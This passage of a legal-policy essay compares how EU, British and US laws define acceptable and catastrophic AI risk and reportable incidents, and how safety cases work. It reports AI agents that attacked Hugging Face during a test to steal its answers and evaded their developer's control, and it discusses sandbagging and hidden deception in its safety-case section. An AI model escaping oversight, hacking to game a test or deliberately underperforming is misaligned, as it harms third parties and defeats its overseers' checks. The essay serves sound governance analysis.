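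The company adds a safety margin to the results before comparing them with its criteria. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the margin accounts for gaps in the tests and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. The company must also allow for later improvements in the model's abilities. Suppose the model completes 38 tasks, and the testers think that better prompting could add 8 and expected improvements another 7. The adjusted score is 53, so the company must treat the model as higher-tier and apply the stricter safeguards. A more optimistic company might add only 5 and keep the same model in the lower tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, which is almost as open to judgment as "reasonable".

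Next the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Under Commitment 4, in the European Commission's wording, the decision "whether or not to proceed" depends on this finding. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again. A signatory has therefore accepted a release ban similar to New York's, except that the company is the first to apply it and uses its own criteria.

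Finally, before putting the model on the market, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as the law firm BCLP notes. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margins the company used, and what foreseeable changes would undermine its reasoning.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing the criteria beforehand prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because the chapter allows a provider to confirm its framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may already have most of its test results, and to revise the framework later. The provider must record what it changed and why, which would at least help the AI Office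 notice if it loosened its criteria to allow a release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Once the company has written down its limit, an outsider can criticize the choice of 50 tasks instead of arguing about whether the company is responsible in general.

In August 2025 Gounardes and Bores argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that developers had undermined their own objections to the New York bill by signing the Code. Their argument has merit because the signatories had agreed not to release models with unacceptable risks. But a company could reasonably find the Code more predictable, since it would know its own criteria in advance but not what a New York court would find unreasonable.

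### Who can overrule a developer in the EU

The AI Office does not approve models before release, but it can demand documents and test a model itself. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore overrule a provider's own finding that a risk is acceptable, though the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

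These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Contested cases will likely take longer. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission imposed its first fine in December 2025, about two years after opening its first case, against X. At that pace, the Commission would not reach a contested decision on what counts as an acceptable systemic risk until about 2028.

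The regulator will also need enough experts to question a developer's tests. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists even though it had no regulations to enforce.

### Reasonable practicability in Britain

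British employers have had a general duty since 1974 to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". A prosecuted employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The classic interpretation of the phrase comes from an earlier case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the unsupported side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal replied that the Board did not have to shore up every roadway, but did have to consider how dangerous each one was and what it would cost to make it safe.

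In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Learned Hand's formula excuses a company from any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, whereas *Edwards* requires the precaution unless it costs far more.

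In an earlier example, a month of outside testing cost $20 million and was expected to prevent $7.5 million of harm. Under Hand's formula, the developer could skip it. Under *Edwards*, the developer could skip it only if a cost 2.7 times the benefit were grossly disproportionate, and British courts have never fixed a multiple. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested a multiple of about 2 where the risk to the public was low and about 10 where it was high. By those multiples, a developer would have to pay for the testing if its model's risk was high and might be excused if it was low, so experts who disagreed about the risk would still disagree about whether the testing was required.

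The European Commission challenged the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). A 1989 directive requires employers to "ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect" of their work, and lets states relieve them of responsibility only for certain unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that the British phrase created a wider exception, because an employer could escape liability by showing that a precaution cost too much. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements.

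"Reasonably practicable" survived the challenge, but the judgment is weak evidence that the phrase is clear, because the Commission had argued that it demanded too little of employers, not that they could not understand it. The judgment does suggest that a safety duty can take account of cost even where EU legislation states the duty in nearly absolute terms.

### Britain's numerical limits

Reasonable practicability concerns precautions, so on its own it might allow a very dangerous activity that nobody could make safer. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), therefore also judges the risk that remains after precautions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that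 inspectors would not usually ask for more precautions. A risk between the two is tolerable, provided the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

For risks of death, the guidance gives these figures:

| Risk | Annual probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |
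| Death of any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of broadly acceptable risk |
| One accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit of tolerable risk |

The last figure is the most relevant to catastrophic AI risk. HSE based its limits for such accidents on a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After Parliament discussed the danger and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The figure therefore comes from a political decision about one place, and scientists could not have calculated it from accident data alone.

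British practice is less mechanical than the table suggests. HSE calls its figures guidelines and warns against treating them as "rigid benchmarks". It says the limit for accidents with many deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a stadium. For major industrial installations, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are "purely societally based", where the concern is the number of people who might die together rather than the danger to any one person. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that inspectors should consider the possibility of many simultaneous deaths when judging gross disproportion.

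A low figure doesn't always settle whether a risk is acceptable, either. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. But HSE took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk than average and the public was rightly angry about it.

### Weighing benefits without an upper limit

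*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of both. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, contains a nearly identical definition.

A standard that weighs an AI model's benefits against its risks is more informative than New York's undefined "unreasonable risk", which leaves open whether benefits count. It resembles the US rule for medical devices, but a doctor can compare a device's benefits and risks for the same group of patients. The profits and medical advances from an AI model may go to different people than those a disaster would kill.

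The definition could also permit enormous risks. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The benefits outweigh the expected loss of $100 billion. Yet if the disaster would kill at least 50 people, the risk is 500 times Britain's limit. HSE wrote that criteria based on costs and benefits "do not impose an upper bound on risk", and its framework uses such weighing only for risks below the limit.

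### One in 5,000 applied to a frontier model

A law might bar the release of any model whose chance of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Experts might put a new model's annual chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The model would pass at the lowest estimate, which is half the limit, and fail at the highest, which is 50 times the limit.

The developer could not settle the dispute with a clean record. It would need about 15,000 years of operation without such a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that they occur less than once in 5,000 years. (Ten comparable models in use for a year would count as ten years.) Chemical engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of valves, pipes and tanks. Nobody has similar figures for how often an attacker will get past a model's safeguards and then succeed in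 making a weapon.

In its earlier guidance on nuclear power, HSE acknowledged that many experts had considered risk estimates too uncertain and too difficult for the public to grasp. It published figures anyway because it believed people ought to have an accurate account of the dangers. That is a good argument for making AI developers publish their estimates, but a weaker one for penalizing a company whose estimate later looks too low.

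Averaging experts' estimates does not settle whether a risk is within the legal limit unless the law also specifies how to combine them. Suppose nine of ten experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, which passes. The mean is about 1 in 900, which is more than five times the limit.

A drafter would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each company or perhaps the whole industry. If a company offers ten models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, every model passes on its own, but together they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. HSE deals with this by assessing everything that one company controls at an industrial site as a single activity, but AI models have no sites.

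If the permitted frequency of larger disasters fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 5,000 people would have to be rarer than 1 in 500,000 a year, and one that killed a million would have to be rarer than 1 in 100 million. Those limits may be sensible, but experts who cannot tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk could hardly confirm that a model met them.

A numerical limit in the statute would settle how much risk is acceptable. If everyone agreed that a model's risk was 1 in 1,000 and the limit was lower, its developer could not argue that faster medical research made the risk reasonable, because the legislature would already have decided that it was too high. A limit would also give developers a target and make it easier to tell whether two experts disagree about how large the risk is or about how much risk to accept.

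But it does not settle how sure anyone has to be. With the same ten experts, a state that had to prove the risk was above 1 in 5,000 would probably lose, since nine of them estimated a lower risk. If the developer instead had to show with high confidence that the risk was below the limit, the tenth expert's estimate might be enough to stop the release.

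## How laws define catastrophic harm

An attack that kills 51 people is large enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but it is harder to tell whether a model "materially contributed" to it. AI safety laws usually state the size of the harm in deaths or dollars, but describe the model's part in it with words such as "material" and "enable". Many cases will depend on how those words are interpreted, because a criminal who uses a model will usually also have relied on other things, such as books, accomplices and laboratory equipment.

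### Three definitions compared

SB 1047 addressed models that could "cause or materially enable a critical harm", according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on, use of, or release of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

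The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act used SB 1047's term, "critical harm", but specified a number of casualties. Legislators later rewrote the text to match SB 53.

| Law | People harmed | Property loss | Link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes | "Cause or materially enable" |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "Caused or materially enabled" |
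| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Materially contribute" |

Legislators could easily have chosen a figure other than 50. The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 still set the threshold at 100 people. But a developer, an auditor and a judge can all apply a threshold of 50 in the same way once they know how many people an attack hurt.

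The figures still leave a few borderline cases. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and it can be unclear what counts as a single incident. If a model attacks 30 hospitals over two weeks and each loses $40 million, the total is $1.2 billion, but the loss from each attack is far below the threshold. SB 1047 avoided this problem for critical infrastructure by covering a series of cyberattacks as well as a single one. SB 53 is clearer about which losses count. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

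SB 53 covers fewer human-directed cyberattacks than SB 1047 did. Suppose a gang follows a model's precise instructions to shut down a power grid, causing $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 expressly covered such instructions. Under SB 53, the attack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight or evaded someone's control. A person who picks the target, starts a hundred AI agents and leaves them unattended has exercised some oversight, and the statute gives no test for whether it was meaningful.

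### Help that was also in a textbook

Suppose a criminal asks a model how to make a poison gas, follows its answer and kills 60 people. Every fact in the answer was also in university textbooks. The death toll exceeds SB 53's threshold, so whether the case counts under the law depends on the model's role.

Both California bills contain an exception for public information. SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, which the statute calls a foundation model. The exception plainly covers a textbook page recited by the model, but not advice to the criminal on correcting a mistake that the model found in a photograph of his equipment, because no textbook contains that advice.

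In an intermediate case, a model might collect public facts from 40 books and arrange them into a plan, not itself public, for someone with no training. The developer would say that the information is substantially similar to what is in the books. The state would answer that its form has changed and that this change made it useful to a novice. Two judges who had read the plan and all 40 books could still disagree, so the standard is vague in the strict sense.

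The two bills also differ on whether a developer can cite another model as a source of the same information. SB 1047 made an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from any source except a model the bill covered, so a developer could have cited a smaller model that gave the same answer. SB 53 rules this out by excluding foundation models of any size as sources. This prevents developers from citing one another's models to excuse their own, but the exception might not apply to information that anyone can get from a free chatbot.

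### "Foreseeable" and "material"

If the exception does not apply, the risk must still have been foreseeable. A method's publication in textbooks makes the risk easier to foresee, because the developer should expect its model to have learned the method. Most large developers also name chemical and biological weapons as dangers in their own safety frameworks. The word "foreseeable" is more likely to matter when a model causes a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar way.

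Courts can reach different conclusions about whether the same harm was foreseeable when they hear different evidence. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding on a wharf ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for such cases, ruled in 1961 that the people responsible for the leak could not have foreseen that the oil would burn on water. In 1966, in a suit by the owner of the damaged ships, it heard different evidence and decided that a competent ship's engineer would have recognized a small but real risk of fire. An AI developer's tests and internal warnings could be equally important evidence, because they show what its engineers knew.

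"Material" presumably excludes risks too small to matter, but SB 53 does not set a minimum. One possible meaning comes from American securities law, where the Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. If a court borrowed that test, almost any real chance of a catastrophe might be material, because every harm SB 53 covers is very large. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to one expected death.

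A developer could reply that the statute's figures already address the size of the harm, so "material" must set a minimum probability, or it would add almost nothing. Both readings are reasonable, and they would produce different results for the unlikely but very deadly events the law is mainly about.

### "Materially contribute" and "materially enable"

In the poison gas case, the model contributed to the deaths in the sense that the criminal followed its answer, but he might have succeeded with a textbook instead. Older accident law has two approaches to such cases, and they give opposite results.

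In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish foundry worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have removed had materially contributed to the disease. It treated any contribution that was more than negligible as material. Under this test, an AI model's answer that made a more than negligible contribution to a catastrophe would count, even if the same information was available in a library.

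Under California's standard jury instruction on causation, conduct is usually not a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have occurred without it. If a criminal who used an AI model would have succeeded just as well with a textbook, the model was usually not a substantial factor. SB 53 uses "materially contribute" instead of "substantial factor", and a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant something different.

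A court could estimate, though not know for certain, whether the criminal would have succeeded without the model. Suppose people like him succeed 1 time in 100 with textbooks alone and 3 times in 100 with the model. If one of them succeeds with the model, the chance that he would have failed without it is two in three, so the model probably made the difference. If the model had raised the rate only from 2 to 3 in 100, the chance would be one in three, and the model probably would not have made the difference. Both estimates assume that the model never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded with textbooks. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995). Applying California law, it required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

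A similar test would make "materially contribute" more predictable for developers, which already run experiments comparing novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet. But a model that raised novices' success rate by half could lead to many more deaths and still not meet the test. The state could argue that a law meant to prevent catastrophes should not use a cutoff courts developed to decide who pays compensation after an injury.

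"Materially enable", the phrase in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, has a less established meaning. It must cover something short of causing the harm, since both texts mention causing separately. Enabling an attack can mean making it possible for someone who could not have done it before, or only making it much easier. A model that helps a novice who could not follow the textbook enables the attack in the first sense. If it only saves a trained chemist a month of reading, it may enable the attack, but only in the second sense.

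The same answer from a model could therefore enable one criminal and not another. A court can deal with this in a trial about a known attacker. It is harder for a developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of people, because the developer has to guess which of them would misuse it and how much those people already know.

### The Hugging Face incident

An event in July 2026 tested California's definitions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to KQED. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had given its agents a cybersecurity test and that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part.

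SB 53's reporting duty applies only to a "critical safety incident", of which the statute lists four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
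4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

The first and third items require an injury, and the attack caused no known injuries. OpenAI could therefore have lost control of hundreds of agents without having to report it under the third item.

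The second is less simple than it looks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, so the natural reading is that it materializes only when a harm of that size occurs. But the agents appear to have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and to have evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. One could argue that part of such a risk materialized when they attacked a real company, even though the damage was limited. On that reading, however, a trivial theft by an unsupervised agent might also count.

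Only the fourth item could plausibly have required a report. It has several parts, and OpenAI could have disputed at least three of them.

The first is deception. An agent that escapes its developer's controls through an unlocked way out of a testing environment has not necessarily deceived anyone, but one that falsifies its records to hide the escape has. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026), Governor Newsom described agents working to "defeat security protocols" and, in some instances, going undetected for months. He did not name the incidents, and an agent can go undetected without deceiving anyone. Detailed records of what the agents did might mostly settle whether they deceived anyone.

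OpenAI could also invoke the exception for tests. The agents attacked while it was testing their hacking skills, so it could say that it had designed the test to bring out this behaviour, but that argument is weak. The behaviour in question is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and a test of hacking skill is not designed to produce that, let alone an attack on another company.

The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that the attack on a real company showed this large group of agents to be more dangerous than anyone had assumed. OpenAI could answer that the agents were just as dangerous the day before, so the incident revealed a risk without increasing it. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase, so better evidence about the attack would not resolve this disagreement.

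At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois required a report. Snow was right about the requirements that depend on injury, but LawAI's doubt about the fourth item seems better founded, unless the state had evidence that no agent deceived OpenAI.

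The developer has to interpret the definition first, because its 15-day reporting period begins when it discovers a critical safety incident. If it decides that an event does not qualify, the state may never learn of it. Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have submitted one, but victims often do not know that an AI model was responsible. A developer in doubt still has some reason to report, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

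OpenAI disclosed its role without waiting for officials to decide whether it had to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked in August for a stronger version of the law, which it had opposed. The state's attorney general also subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state can therefore investigate an incident that a developer did not have to report, but only if it learns of the incident.

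SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Its definition of a safety incident did not require an injury, and it included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made the same argument about which risk had increased. Wiener, who wrote both bills, called California's choice of the narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

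### How AB 1 would change the definition

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to consider expanding the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would do so. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the Hugging Face attack or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold. It adds that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

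Under AB 1, developers would have to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would drop from 15 days to 24 hours, or from 24 hours to one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also add state-assigned evaluators and emergency powers.

The main advantage of the wider definition is that the state would learn about dangerous behaviour before it hurt anyone. This fits the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as producing more evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. If most reports come only after someone is injured, much of that evidence arrives after the harm it might have helped prevent. Ziosi likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

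The change would replace borderline cases about harm with borderline cases about control. A definition based on loss of control would plainly include hundreds of agents attacking another company and exclude a spelling mistake in a document. It is less clear whether it would include a coding agent that an employee tells to fix a fault without touching the company's live systems, and that restarts one of them because that is the quickest solution. The agent has disobeyed an instruction but done no lasting damage. If such events count, a large developer might have to report many of them every day, and officials could miss the serious ones. Excluding them would require some test of seriousness, and a word such as "material" could bring back the problem in SB 53.

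Reportable events are easier to define in aviation than in AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board requires aircraft operators to report events such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even when nobody is hurt. These events are narrower than a catastrophe, but an airline can usually tell at once whether one has happened. AI developers have less experience of which failures come before a disaster, so a similar list for AI would probably miss some important ones at first.

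AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. Ziosi describes this as the point when AI "fully automates" AI research and development, possibly causing a very rapid increase in AI abilities. The definition would then include a way of developing AI that might lead to disaster, as well as the disaster itself. The idea of full automation is fairly clear, but companies will approach it gradually. If AI agents propose, run and interpret every experiment, and a researcher approves each plan after reading it for a minute, competent engineers could disagree about whether the research is fully automated.

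### Waiting until a catastrophe is imminent

A draft federal bill from Anthropic takes a narrower approach than AB 1. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (2026), the government could block a model's release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. In effect, only the Commerce Department could stop a model. An independent evaluator registered with the department would periodically assess the developer and its models.

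Critics of such a limit can point to the Hugging Face attack. The agents had already escaped and attacked a company, but it is far from obvious that they were about to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Under a strict reading of "imminent", the government might have had to wait to act until such a model did something worse. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic told Politico the draft contains "sensible policies" from a framework the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. A supporter of the limit could argue that a high threshold makes it harder for officials to abuse a power to block products by using safety as a pretext for punishing a company they dislike.

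This approach makes timing the main source of borderline cases. A newly trained model might help someone build a biological weapon, but only after a year of work by a group that does not yet exist. That danger is not imminent in the everyday sense, but American environmental law uses the word more broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court interpreted a hazardous waste statute's phrase "imminent and substantial endangerment" to mean that the threat must exist at the time of the lawsuit, though its effects could come later. If a court applied that reading to AI, the government could block a dangerous model well before anyone planned an attack.

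If "imminent" has its everyday meaning, the power would be of little use before a model is released, when blocking it does the most good. Drafters who want the government to act at that stage could state that a danger can be imminent even when the resulting harm is years away. That would give officials more discretion, which supporters of a narrow power want to avoid.

### Banning precursors to superintelligence

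The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. These measures do not depend on a count of casualties. The bill has not become law.

Under a ban based on traits, the state needs to show only that a system has a listed trait, which testers may be able to check before release. Nobody has to predict how many people a model might kill, or decide whether it contributed more to the harm than a textbook did, which are some of the hardest questions in SB 53.

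However, abilities that might lead to superintelligence tend to develop by degrees, and existing systems may already have them in a weak form. Critics therefore object that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use, as the magazine *Reason* argued in November. For example, an ordinary coding assistant that speeds up a training program by 2 percent improves other AI software, and so does a system that designs its own successor. Unless the law states how strong the ability must be, a court would have to decide where between these two the ban begins.

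Supporters could reply that a ban has to cover precursors, because officials who waited until a system was plainly superintelligent might no longer be able to stop it. That justifies a ban that begins early, but developers would still not know where it begins. Supporters could also reply that the bill is meant to cover some current systems, since it would also pause advanced development. This reply is consistent, and it makes part of the objection a disagreement about policy, because a law can be very broad without being vague. But the reply would not justify a definition that also covered a harmless coding assistant by accident.

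In November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would leave many existing products alone if it covered only systems that do nearly all the work of building their successors. Developers that still had people approving the agents' plans would then have a strong interest in how much human work was enough to keep them outside the ban.

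## Safety cases as a legal requirement

Under SB 53, a developer decides whether its model poses a catastrophic risk, and the public sees only a summary of its reasoning. A requirement to submit a safety case would make the developer set out its whole argument. In the industries where British law requires this, an operator cannot start work until a regulator accepts the document. Words like "acceptable" are still vague under such a law, but the company learns how the regulator interprets them before it goes ahead.

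### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective is the condition the system has to meet, such as a limit on risk. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to show that the system meets the objective. Evidence can include test results, expert opinion and records of how the company trained the model. The scope covers who will use the system, with which safeguards and for how long, because an argument that holds for a chatbot on the company's own servers may fail once anyone can download the model.

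Reviewers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Good test results or a list of the best practices the company followed are therefore not enough to make a safety case. The developer also has to defend its own safety framework, which includes explaining why a model below its chosen danger threshold would be safe enough to release. Under SB 53, it can choose the threshold and simply report that its model falls below it.

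### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and has to show that it can't help an untrained person break into the software that runs a water plant. The simplest approach is an inability argument, the claim that the model would be harmless even without safeguards because it lacks the necessary skill. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed argument of this kind for cyberattacks. A much shorter one might look like this:

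| Part | What the developer writes | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable risk of an attack on a water plant | How much risk is unacceptable |
| Scope | For one year, customers use the model on the developer's servers and cannot retrain it | Whether people will really use it this way |
| Argument, first step | An untrained attacker would need the model to find a flaw in the plant's software | Whether there is an easier route, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password |
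| Argument, second step | A model that cannot find flaws in practice programs cannot find them in a real plant | Whether the practice programs are a fair substitute |
| Evidence | The model found no flaw in 300 attempts | Whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities |

Even the evidence in a safety case, which looks like its most objective part, depends on judgment. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A computer can mark the result, since the model either finds the string or doesn't, but the result matters only if the practice programs are a fair substitute for real ones. To decide what score would be worrying, testers also need to know how well novices and trained apprentices do on the same exercises, and volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals.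 A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose exercises the model will fail. Their template lists such weak points, called "defeaters", next to the claims they threaten.

The objective is the least definite part of a safety case. Goemans and colleagues expressed it in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably. They also assumed that someone else had already decided how much risk was acceptable, taking the benefits of AI into account. Buhl and colleagues give a numerical example: a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a legislature required a safety case without setting an objective, whoever wrote or reviewed the document would have to decide how much risk was too much. The format would still help reviewers who disagreed about a model find the exact step on which they differed.

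### What 300 failed attempts can show

Suppose the model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, a statistician sets this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 failures, the model's chance of success could still be as high as about 1 percent per attempt. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 trials without a success. A single success in 300 trials would raise it from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

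A ceiling of 1 percent applies to one attempt. If 100 people a year tried to attack a plant with the model's help, and each had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63 percent. At 1 in 5,000 per attempt, it would fall to 2 percent. To compare its test results with an annual limit on disasters, such as Britain's figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people, the developer therefore also has to estimate how many people will try and how much harm a successful attack would do.

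Trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. The 300 attempts might be 30 attempts at each of ten practice programs. If the model gets the same result every time it attempts a given program, the repeats add no information, and ten independent failures put the ceiling on the success rate at about 26 percent.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose 1 attacker in 50 uses a technique that the testers never thought of, and it always works. All 15,000 test attacks could fail, yet 2 percent of real attacks would succeed, 100 times the ceiling the developer had calculated.

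The formula also fails if the model performs worse in tests than it could. Testers may have written poor instructions or left out a tool that a real attacker would use. More troubling, the model may deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Suppose experts think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous skill and will show it, a 45 percent chance that it lacks the skill, and a 5 percent chance that it has the skill and will hide it. If the model then fails a very long series of tests, they can rule out the first possibility. The other two chances double, to 90 percent that the model lacks the skill and 10 percent that it is hiding it, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce the 10 percent.

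In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI regulation in general demands safety claims that behavioural tests cannot verify. They accept that tests can show that a model has an ability, and can often settle narrower questions such as whether it is biased. But they argue that tests cannot show the absence of hidden goals or deception, because a model that hides them produces the same test results as one that never had them. After reviewing 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they conclude that SB 53 presumes evidence that independent reviewers cannot currently obtain. This overstates what SB 53 requires, since a developer can comply without proving that anything is absent. Their objection would apply directly to a law that required a safety case covering hidden goals.

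In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but Seth and Sankarapu cite later experiments in which models could tell tests from real use. To counter sandbagging, testers can retrain a model on examples of successful attacks, which makes it harder for the model to hide a skill, though this may fail if the examples are poor. They can also examine the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu describe one study in which simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95 to 99 percent of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Outside reviewers seldom have the access such methods need, but a regulator that could refuse a safety case would be in a good position to insist on it.

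### How British law makes safety cases binding

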